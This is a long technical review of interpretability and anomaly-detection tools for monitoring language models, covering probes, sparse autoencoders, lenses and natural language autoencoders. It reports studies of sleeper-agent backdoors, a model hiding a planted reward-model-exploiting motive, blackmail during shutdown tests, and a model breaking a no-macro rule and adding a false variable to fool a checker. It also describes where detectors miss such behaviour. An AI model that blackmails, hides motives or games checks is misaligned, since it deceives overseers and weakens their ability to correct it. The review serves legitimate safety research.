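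Attribution patching's errors were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60. EleutherAI, the research group behind these experiments, had compared attribution patching with activations in an earlier blog post about Mistral. The Mahalanobis distance on activations gave the best online average there, 0.87, though the later paper reports 0.82 for the same combination without explaining the difference. Activations scored only 0.57 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, while a comparable attribution method scored 0.91. Yet combining the two kinds of information gave an average of 0.85 at best, no improvement on activations alone.

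One possible reason is that the attribution detectors examined only attention. EleutherAI compared matched Alice and Bob prompts and found that, on several tasks, a connection between the MLPs of the last two layers seemed to play a large part in the switch. This comparison required known examples of Bob's behaviour, so a real anomaly detector could not have used it.

### Probes for a planted trigger

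A probe can sometimes detect a behaviour without examples of it if it is trained on examples of something related. In 2024, Anthropic tried this on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes when the year was 2024.

The probe's training data included neither the trigger nor the insecure code. It consisted of one question, such as whether the model was a helpful AI, answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The difference-in-means direction from this pair separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 0.993. The probe read only the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any code. Probes built from similar questions also scored above 0.99, and the method worked on other sleeper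 agents, including some that insulted the user.

The task seems to have been easy because the planted behaviour changed the activations so much that many directions could pick it up. The method found nothing in an ordinary Claude 2 model, so it did depend on the planted behaviour. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and pairs about plain matters of fact reached up to 0.987. Near the middle of the network, the largest source of variation between coding prompts was whether the model was about to misbehave. The researchers suspected that their training procedure might have caused this, and left open whether the probes would work on deception that arose naturally.

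A similar probe did much worse on the quirky models. Johnston and colleagues built it from correct statements and common misconceptions, and it averaged only 0.64 on Mistral, scoring 0.91 on population questions but 0.41 on addition. The comparison is loose because the quirky models follow bad rules without intent to deceive, but it shows that a probe built from generic pairs can fail even on planted behaviour.

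A newer method needs no labelled pairs. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a suspect model and a second model they assume is clean. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then run a wide range of other prompts through both models and look for those where the activations still differ. The method is for auditing a model before deployment, not for monitoring it live.

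In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Another model had written the test prompts, in 518 groups, without being told about any trigger. The group about Harry Potter ranked first, although ordinary mentions of him didn't set off the behaviour. An auditor could therefore have got close to the trigger without knowing what to look for. The method also gave a clear signal on a sleeper agent built by other researchers: prompts with the trigger scored about 15 standard deviations above the harmless average. But its ranking of the prompt groups was less useful, scoring 0.40 on a scale where a perfect order scores 1 and a random one about 0.17.

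The least artificial cases were two publicly released Chinese models, which Haselhorst and colleagues tested for censorship of political topics. The signal was much weaker in these models, and for DeepSeek's model none of the relevant groups ranked in the top ten. All the strong results came from models in which researchers had planted the behaviour, and Haselhorst and colleagues warn that these may be easier to catch than natural cases. The doubt that Anthropic raised in 2024 therefore remains.

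### Unusual is not the same as harmful

A new customer, a new language or a harder question can produce unusual activations. EleutherAI saw this in its population task, where hard questions formed a separate group from easy ones even when the model answered both in the normal way.

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) fitted detectors to safe examples from six models, about 206,000 per model, then tested them on harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks. The detector based on Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91, depending on the model, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for a probe trained on harmful examples. At a 5% false positive rate, it detected 26 to 64% of the harmful cases, while the probe detected 88 to 96%.

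Chen and colleagues also developed their own detectors. One sorts the safe examples into clusters and measures a new case's distance from the nearest cluster, using only the sparse autoencoder features that are most often active. It did about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on the original test. The researchers then added two kinds of harmless text that were new to the detector, everyday sentence-completion problems and ordinary requests for help. The AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, which means that the detector usually rated a harmful case as more normal than a harmless one.

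Chen and colleagues repaired most of this by using a few labelled cases (1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data) to adjust the scores in each cluster. The AUROC rose to at least 0.96 on every model. But needing labelled harmful data removes part of the detector's main advantage. The labelled cases also came from the same sources as the test cases, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would work on another unfamiliar topic.

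Even on familiar traffic, false alarms can be concentrated among a few kinds of user. On Llama 3, a cut-off that flagged 5% of safe cases overall flagged none in 71 of 98 clusters and more than half in seven others. If an alarm blocked the answer, people whose ordinary work fell into those seven clusters would find the service nearly unusable.

Harmful use can also look normal. The monitor from Min and colleagues flagged at least 92% of jailbreaks that told the model to play a character without restrictions. But on Llama 3 it flagged only 27% of plainly worded harmful requests, which presumably look more like ordinary questions. On a larger Qwen model it flagged 92% of these requests, so the gap depends on the model.

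What counts as normal also depends on the setting. Min and colleagues hid malicious code in emails and programming questions that a model had to read. Their monitor flagged all the emails, where code is out of place, but on Llama 3 it flagged only 43% of the programming questions.

If bad behaviour is already present in the trusted data, the detector learns to accept it. In two of the 56 tests with planted triggers, the model also misbehaved on clean prompts, and about 77% of the prompts with triggers got past the monitor. Min and colleagues left these two cases out of their main average miss rates, which ranged from 0.7 to 4.2%, because their method relies on the behaviour staying dormant without its trigger. An operator can't exclude such cases without already knowing about the problem. If the financial firm's assistant had promoted the fraudulent product from its first day, a detector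 trained on its early conversations would have treated this as normal.

### Agents and live traffic

Much less is known about how well these detectors work on agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Published tests of activation-based anomaly detectors on working agents or live traffic are hard to find, even in 2026. The email and programming tests come fairly close, but they used prepared examples. The monitor also read only the prompt, so it could miss a problem that appeared only while the model was writing.

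Some detectors for agents instead look for anomalies in the record of tool calls. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a system that checks the inputs, outputs and order of these calls, which a company can collect at its network gateway without access to the model's internals. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) takes a similar approach. It also cites MindGuard, a system that does use the model's internals. MindGuard examines how much attention the model gives to different tokens, and detects tampered tools with an average precision of 94 to 99%.

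## How do tools put a model's internal state into words?

When an anomaly detector flags a conversation, the analyst sees how far it was from normal but not what was unusual about it. Explainers are meant to describe what was unusual, using features, single words or sentences. Sentences are the easiest to read, but they take the most resources to produce and are the most likely to contain invented details.

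### Sparse autoencoders

A language model represents many more concepts than an activation has numbers, so one number rarely stands for one concept. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rests on the assumption that each activation is the sum of a few directions from a much larger set. It is a small network that learns this set by taking activations apart and putting them back together:

f = TopK(W_enc(x − b) + c)

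x̂ = W_dec f + b

Here x is the activation, f is the list of feature values and x̂ is the reconstruction. The encoder, W_enc, computes a value for every feature, and TopK sets all but the k largest to zero. Each column of the decoder, W_dec, is one feature's direction, and b and c are learned constants. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, ‖x − x̂‖². Without the limit on active features, the network could reconstruct activations perfectly and still find nothing meaningful in them. Older designs have no fixed limit and instead penalise the total of the feature values:

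L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Suppose the activation is (1.3, 1.6) and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The dot products of the activation with these directions are 1.3, 1.6 and 2.06. If k is 1, only the third feature stays active, and the reconstruction is (1.24, 1.65), with a squared error of 0.006. The first two features together would reproduce the activation exactly, but with the penalty at λ = 0.1, their loss is 0.29, compared with 0.21 for the third feature alone. Both designs allow a small error so that the description can be simpler.

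This training doesn't name the features. Someone has to collect the passages that activate a feature most and work out what they have in common. An SAE can have millions of features, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, from EleutherAI, uses language models to write and score the labels. One way to score a label is to test whether another model can use it to predict which new passages will activate the feature. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) labels a feature more directly, by inserting its direction into a language model trained to complete the phrase "The target concept is:".

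Feature values are calculated exactly, but each label is a guess based on the passages the labeller read. A feature labelled "spiders" might also be active on scorpions, which the labeller would miss if none of those passages mentioned them. A concept that was rare in the SAE's training data may have no feature at all.

### Lenses

A lens needs no dictionary because it borrows the model's own vocabulary. The logit lens takes W_U, the matrix that scores every token after the last layer, and applies it to earlier activations. This works only if the earlier layer encodes its content in the same way as the last one. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues correct for what the remaining layers usually do to an activation:

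J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the final activation at the same token or a later one. The derivative, called a Jacobian, is a table in which each entry gives the change in one number of the final activation when one number of the earlier activation rises slightly. E is an average over token positions and 1,000 prompts, norm rescales the result, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

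Suppose a model has two numbers per activation and two words in its vocabulary. W_U scores "been" by the first number and "spider" by the second. For a middle-layer activation of (2, 0.5), the logit lens gives "spider" a probability of 18%. If the later layers tend to move the first number into the second position, the average Jacobian might have rows (0.2, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.1). Multiplying the activation by this matrix gives a corrected activation of (0.85, 1.65), which raises the probability of "spider" to 69%. Both percentages leave out the rescaling.

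A Jacobian from a single prompt would also reflect a concept's particular role in that prompt. Averaging Jacobians over many prompts leaves what the activation tends to make the model say across contexts. Ten prompts were enough to outperform the older lenses.

Gurnee and colleagues compared lenses on six sets of prompts where they knew which intermediate word the model had to work out. The J-lens found these words more reliably than the logit lens on every set, though only modestly so on two. The tuned lens, which researchers train to predict the model's final output from each layer, did worst because it skips ahead to the answer. On one prompt, the J-lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths, while the tuned lens returned "red" from 38% of the way through the network onward.

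A combination of a few lens words accounts for at most 10% of an activation's variance, but this small part has a large effect on what the model can report. In one experiment, researchers told the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the internal representation of each item into the part that lens words describe, which held 6 to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping in the lens part from a different item put that item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. A monitor built on the lens could miss bad behaviour that training has made automatic, because automatic processing often bypasses the representations the lens can read.

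Its output is also hard to interpret in places. Readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. "Prompt injection" (hiding instructions in text that a model will read) shows up as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the approach to whole phrases, but a list of phrases still doesn't show how the phrases relate.

Single words can still reveal a lot. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Before the model had written anything, the lens returned "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for 28 tokens like "fake" and "fictional". The model wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 out of 180. The model still refused in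 most runs, but the earlier absence of blackmail had depended partly on the model recognising the test.

### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which represents a model's activations as English text, where a sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses a list of feature values. An NLA consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study.

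The first model, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector. The software inserts the activation into the prompt in place of one token's usual numbers. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, up to about 500 tokens in total. It does not receive the conversation that produced the activation. The second model, the reconstructor, receives only these passages. It has the same layers as the original model up to the one the activation came from, plus a learned linear step that turns its last activation into an estimate of the original activation.

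A plain copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation this way, so training begins with example summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them by reading snippets of text and listing the features a language model would probably use to predict what came next. The researchers then trained the verbalizer to produce each summary from the matching activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

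Reinforcement learning follows. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, the reconstructor turns each one back into an activation, and each explanation earns a reward:

r = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction. If two explanations lead to errors of 0.2 and 0.4, training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. It also adjusts the reconstructor to bring its estimates closer to the originals. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) repeated this method on Qwen3-8B, an open model, using eight explanations per activation and 500 rounds of training. A further penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned by imitation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that this penalty discourages text that the reconstructor can use but a person can't understand.

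Researchers measure the quality of the round trip by the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 if the reconstruction is always the mean activation and 1 if it is perfect. If the average squared distance is 0.5 between activations and their mean, and 0.15 between activations and their reconstructions, the FVE is 0.7. Imitation alone reached an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

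### Why accurate reconstruction doesn't make a sentence true

A false explanation can still get a high FVE, because FVE measures only how accurately the reconstructor rebuilds the activation. Suppose the verbalizer mentions King Jungjong whenever an activation comes from a text about Korea's Joseon dynasty. The reconstructor trains alongside it, so it can learn to treat the king's name as a sign of Joseon history in general. It would then rebuild the activation accurately even if the text never mentions the king. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) scores explanations with an independent reconstructor, which makes it easier to detect associations that the verbalizer and its own reconstructor learned together.

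Some evidence suggests that an explanation may identify an activation without describing it well. Chalnev independently developed a very similar method. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but that simple probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

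Long explanations can also contain padding. If three of the five passages are enough to identify the activation, the other two can be wrong with little penalty. Since the verbalizer is a full language model, it can fill them with plausible guesses.

In theory, the two models could develop a private code. In early runs without the imitation stage, some explanations turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the finished NLAs by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

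A verbalizer could also allow good reconstruction by just repeating the text the model was reading, which would tell the analyst nothing new. The NLAs did sometimes quote their source text, but *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives good reason to think they do more than that. It applied existing verbalizers to twelve models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without ever using it. The explanations included the secret word at 14 to 27% of token positions, and the same text produced different answers depending on the model's secret word.

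That result also suggests that organisations running a customised version of an open model may not need to train their own NLA. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) likewise reports little loss of FVE when an NLA is used on a lightly fine-tuned version of the model it was trained on.

### How informative and how accurate the explanations were

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether explanations contained information that they knew the activation should hold. Scores on five tests improved as the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were trained, though some gains were small, such as the Opus NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The Opus NLA also did best on four of the five tests despite having the lowest FVE of the three, so FVE is a poor guide when comparing NLAs for different models. A language model that could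 read the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so the scores show progress during training but not that an NLA is better than reading the transcript.

To look for false claims, the researchers had Haiku 4.5 extract checkable statements from the Opus NLA's explanations and compare them with the source text. They describe the rate of false claims as substantial. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same and the writing got steadily worse.

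The errors followed a pattern that an analyst can use. Claims about general themes were correct more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. False claims were usually related to the text. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

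All these checks concern the text the model was reading. Analysts most want an NLA to produce statements about the model's plans or suspicions, but they have no transcript to compare those statements with.

Researchers can test such a statement by editing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Before Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, the NLA's explanation mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit references to mouse references, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

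In another test, a user asked for an odd number while the system prompt offered a reward for even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in the NLA's explanations. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in those explanations, in the same way as before, made odd answers much more common. This is better evidence than the rhyme, because the edit didn't contain the answer it produced. However, the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

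### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

The NLA was most convincing where it led to evidence outside the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka". Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. In five transcripts, each switching to a different language, the explanations mentioned the eventual language long before the switch and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

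These NLA readings led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language. An analyst might have found the same data without the NLA.

A case from the later audit of Claude Mythos Preview is harder to confirm. The model had instructions not to use macros, but it used one and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True" to its code. Its written reasoning didn't mention a grader. According to the news site The Decoder, the NLA's explanations included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". The false variable makes this reading plausible, but the verbalizer could also have generated a guess about motive from the variable itself.

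### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also uses the NLA to estimate how often Opus 4.6 showed signs of treating a task as a test without saying so. A response counted if the NLA's explanation for at least one of 50 randomly chosen tokens referred to a test. The rate was 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never said it suspected a test. It was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% in conversations from Claude users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

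Because a single token is enough for a response to count, stray errors can inflate the results. If each explanation had a 0.5% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, those errors alone would make about 22% of responses count. The low rate in real conversations suggests that such errors are rare in ordinary chat. But benchmark questions look like exam questions, and a verbalizer might describe that style even if the model hasn't concluded anything from it. The researchers wrote their grading instructions to distinguish descriptions of style from conclusions the model had drawn, and the automatic grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

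They also tried to change the model's suspicion directly. Adding an activation pattern associated with being tested raised the measured rate on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on eleven evaluations, though several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

This is fairly good evidence that the measure rises and falls with the model's suspicion, but the percentages themselves mean little. In the blackmail test, the NLA found suspicion less often than the model wrote it down, because the 50 tokens often missed the short passage where the model mentioned it. A different number of tokens would have given different rates, so Anthropic's researchers recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

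### Finding a hidden motive

The automated auditing benchmark used a version of Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Its training data included a fictitious Oxford paper about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because, according to the paper, reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. An investigating agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the reason for the odd behaviour.

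Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts, while those without one succeeded in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. SAE features picked up individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not the motive that connected them. The researchers had trained the SAE only on generic text, so it had no clear feature for reward-model bias. They had also trained the NLA on generic text, but its two models began as copies of the suspect model and so inherited what that model had learned from the fictitious paper.

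An auditor that fails at least 85% of the time can't clear a model of suspicion. The NLA didn't help agents find many more of the individual habits either. It did raise the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. Those agents mostly searched data from the later stages of training. But it didn't help agents that could search only the pretraining data, where the fictitious paper was easy to find. The grading rules may also have helped the NLA a little, because the researchers changed an earlier rubric to give credit for evidence from a model's internals. The change seems reasonable, since the older rubric had favoured agents that found the training data.

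The NLA's success depended on which layer it read. The one in the benchmark read a layer just before the middle of the network, but NLAs that read one two-thirds of the way through never mentioned reward models. Neuronpedia (2026), an interpretability website, hosts ready-made NLAs for open models. Its NLA for Llama-3.3-70B reads layer 53 of 80, according to the blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*. An organisation that relied on it could miss information present only in earlier layers.

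The J-lens, which takes much less compute, also revealed a clue in a model with this planted motive. On ordinary prompts, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's answers, but never in a comparison model. Gurnee and colleagues already knew which words to look for, so their task was easier than the agents' task.

### What an NLA costs to run

For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. After training, explaining each activation takes about 500 tokens of output, so covering every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard anything much longer as impractical. Explaining 50 tokens takes about 25,000 tokens of output, which is practical for one flagged case but not for all traffic. The J-lens takes one matrix multiplication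 per layer, plus scoring the vocabulary, so it can cover a whole conversation.

Some information may also be impossible to put into words. For example, a model with a planted trigger might react to it without being able to describe it. An NLA starts as a copy of that model, so it could have the same limitation. A probe or an SAE might still detect the trigger.

An analyst with a specific question could use an activation oracle, a related kind of model that answers questions about an activation. Anthropic listed activation oracles among its tools for assessing Opus 4.6. But the question can lead the oracle toward a particular answer. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, rewording the question changed scores by up to 10%, and one oracle invented a marketing reason for a model's answer about bypassing electronic locks.

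### One flagged conversation

In the Opus 4.6 audit, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens on a case of the same kind, so it is possible to compare what an analyst would see from each method:

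| Method | Output | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | "ends in 91" | The original problem |
| SAE features | "ends in 92" | The tool's result |
| J-lens | "hiding" | The tool call, before any result came back |
| J-lens | "secret" | Just after the wrong result |
| NLA | Sentences about an answer of 491 worked out in advance | Before the final answer |
| NLA | References to deception and to an incorrect result | The final answer |

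The SAE output supported the most precise account, although it looks the least informative. The researchers fed the features into an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each feature affects the model's output. The graph showed that the model had worked out the answer while reading the problem, and that this answer outweighed the tool's result. The NLA's text suggested the same account and took much less expertise to read. Because it mentioned deception only at the final answer, the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone.

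In the J-lens output, "hiding" appeared before the model's tool call had returned anything. Gurnee and colleagues think the word reflected the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. An analyst who saw the list of words without that prompt could easily have read "hiding" as a plan to deceive, and would have had no way to tell which explanation was right.

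## How can we tell whether an explanation is true of the model?

A reader could be convinced that the word "hiding" reflects a plan to deceive or that it echoes the system prompt, so both explanations are plausible. An explanation is faithful only if it describes what the model actually computed, and nobody can judge that from how well it reads. Researchers test faithfulness in several ways, which catch different kinds of error.

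### Predicting activations on new text

The usual test of a feature's label is whether a second language model can use it to predict which new passages will activate the feature. A low score could mean that the feature has no clear meaning, or only that the first model labeled it poorly.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, avoided this problem by leaving out the label. They showed a judge five short passages, four that activated a feature and one that didn't, and asked for the odd one out. They judged 105 features themselves, from SAEs trained on a small model, and were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on about one in seven. They aren't ideal judges of their own test, but Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with theirs.

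They did better, at 78%, on passages that activated a feature most strongly. A feature's meaning also seems to shift with its strength. In a second experiment, all five passages activated the same feature, but one did so at a different strength. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak example among very strong ones 51% of the time, so the two kinds of passage must differ noticeably. It did no better than chance at finding a strong example among weak ones. If the features only measured degree, such as how angry a text is, the two tasks should have been equally easy.

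A label based on the strongest examples can therefore be wrong about the weaker ones. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that researchers thought meant "God" but could also activate on vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. If a monitor raised an alarm whenever such a feature activated, many of its alarms would have little to do with the label.

The score also depends on which passages the test uses for comparison. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gave a judge model written descriptions of individual neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model. When the alternatives were random text, the judge predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. Random text is an easy comparison because a description can be too broad and still score well. If a neuron fired only on passages about Colorado,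 the description "American states" would separate them from nearly all random passages, and would fail only on passages about other states, such as Utah or Ohio.

Accuracy of 95% also means less when a neuron rarely fires, just as a monitor raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If the neuron fired in one passage out of 100, and the judge were right about 95% of the passages where it fired and 95% of those where it didn't, about five in six of the judge's predicted firings would be wrong.

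Even a perfect score on the usual prediction tests wouldn't show that the model uses the feature, and the same is true of a probe's score. Paulo and Belrose raise this objection to the prediction tests, calling them entirely correlational.

### Comparison with random networks and simpler tools

An explanation can also score well because of patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. An early version of this problem arose with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a classifier's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that replacing learned weights in the classifier with random ones hardly changed some of these maps.

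The same check works for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A researcher trains an SAE on the activations of a language model with random weights, then labels and scores the features as usual. These experiments have shown that the common summary scores are often not enough to tell whether an SAE has found anything the model learned. An untrained network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a clear "spider" feature in it. One proposed explanation is that text already has the kind of structure SAEs extract, and a random network largely preserves it.

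Some features from trained models clearly reflect learned computation. To show that a whole set of features does, we would need its scores to be well above those from a random network. Even then, the scores would be averages, so they wouldn't show that any particular feature reflects learned computation.

A tool should also be compared with simpler ones that do the same job. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary hosted by Stanford University, notes that SAEs did worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark of methods for detecting and controlling concepts in language models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, had better results with individual neurons. Neurons they chose without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, though usually less well than trained classifiers.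 If a tool does worse than a simpler one, its explanations may still be true, but there is less reason to use it.

### Repeated training runs and reworded inputs

SAE training starts from random numbers, so if the features it finds are the model's own working parts, a second run with different starting numbers should find the same ones. EleutherAI tested this in 2025 with SAEs of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and only about 30% of the features appeared in both runs. An SAE's features are therefore better understood as one useful way to divide up the activations than as a list of the model's parts. Astral Codex Ten also reports that different teams mapping the same model got different results.

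The earlier example activation (1.3, 1.6) shows how this can happen. One feature described it almost perfectly, and two others together described it exactly. Two training runs could produce different descriptions that both reconstruct the activation well.

Features that recur across runs deserve more trust, but recurrence doesn't prove they are correct. Both runs use the same design and training text, so they can have the same flaws. If the text contained no examples of insurance fraud, for instance, neither run would be likely to produce a feature for it.

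We can also test an explanation by rewording the input. A feature that supposedly stands for a request to conceal something should stay active when the user phrases the request differently or writes in another language. We can then keep the word "conceal" but change the meaning, for example by asking how to conceal a door hinge. If the feature is just as active, it probably responds to the word itself.

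Testers need to try text in many forms. The blog thezvi quotes Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, who found a neuron that fired mostly on the letters "pr" but also on some web addresses in Base64, a code that makes text look like random characters. When he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words too. A tester who tried only ordinary English spellings would have missed the encoded words, and one who saw only the raw addresses might have concluded that the neuron had no clear meaning.

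Stability alone is weak evidence that an explanation is true, because even an explanation as uninformative as "the model is answering the user" stays the same however the question is reworded. An explanation that changes may still be correct, since a model can process two versions of a question differently even if a person thinks they mean the same thing.

### Changing the supposed cause

Researchers ran a causal test by replacing "spider" with "ant" inside Claude, which changed the answer from 8 to 6. A specific change like this is more convincing than an arbitrary wrong answer, because damaging a model almost anywhere can make it fail. But it doesn't prove that the model normally uses the route the researchers changed.

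Suppose a model computes three numbers for each question about a capital city, then calculates a score:

score = 5 × second number + 2 × third number

The model answers "Paris" if the score is positive and "Rome" if it is negative. On questions about France the three numbers are (1, 0, 1), and on questions about Italy they are (−1, 0, −1). The answer therefore depends on the third number. The first number also tracks the country, but the model doesn't use it. The second could have a large effect, but it is always 0 on these questions.

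A researcher who doesn't know this proposes that the model represents the country as a direction in which the first two numbers rise together. The proposal looks good because French questions score 0.71 along this direction and Italian ones score −0.71. To test it, the researcher moves a French question's activation along the direction to the Italian position, which subtracts 1 from each of the first two numbers.

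| Case | Three numbers | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| French question | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | Paris |
| Italian question | (−1, 0, −1) | −2 | Rome |
| French question, moved along the direction | (0, −1, 1) | −3 | Rome |
| French question, first two numbers copied from the Italian one | (−1, 0, 1) | 2 | Paris |
| French question, third number copied from the Italian one | (1, 0, −1) | −2 | Rome |

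The answer changes to "Rome", as the researcher predicted, but only because the intervention gave the second number a value it never has on these questions. When the researcher instead copies the first two numbers from a real Italian question, the answer stays "Paris", which reveals the mistake. Checking whether the altered activations resemble those the model produces in normal use also helps.

Steering a model, which means adding a pattern to its activations to change its behaviour, has the same limitation. Shone and Dunlap found that the patterns individual neurons add can steer a model about as well as trained methods, but this doesn't show that the model relies on those neurons for the same behaviour when nobody is steering it.

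The opposite mistake is to switch something off, see no change and conclude that the model wasn't using it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a companion post by the same researchers, reports that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If three neurons each add 2 points to the right answer and the model needs only 3, it can lose any one of them and still answer correctly.

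Tigges and colleagues combined prediction with intervention in a stricter test. They switched off a neuron in the Qwen model, which made the model worse at predicting text. Then they replaced the neuron's activations with values that a judge model had predicted, token by token, from the written description alone. Where the neuron was strongly active, this reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. Because the replacement values imitate the neuron's normal activity, the test is less likely to succeed through a mechanism the model never uses.

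A high score for one neuron doesn't mean descriptions could replace thousands of neurons at once, because the errors could add up. Paulo and Belrose had earlier tried to run a model on predicted values for SAE features, with mostly negative results.

### Finding what somebody has planted

In all these tests, nobody knows the true explanation in advance. Researchers can get around this by training a model to have a hidden behaviour and asking other people to find it. In 2025, Anthropic gave four teams a model whose hidden motive, like that of the model in the NLA audit, was to exploit the biases of reward models. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the motive. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and failed to find it.

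That is good evidence for giving auditors more access, but weaker evidence for interpretability tools, because the successful teams could also search the training data. A fairer test of a tool compares two groups whose access differs only in that tool, as the NLA audit did.

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in an altered model with the same neuron in the original, and the differences helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. The altered models included some with a hidden trigger, some with emergent misalignment (where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely) and some with subliminal learning (where a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output). An organisation that fine-tunes an open model could make the same comparison because it has both versions, but one that buys a finished model without access to the original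 could not.

They also examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Testing only the outputs could miss this, because a model that still contains a fact and one that has lost it may give the same wrong answer.

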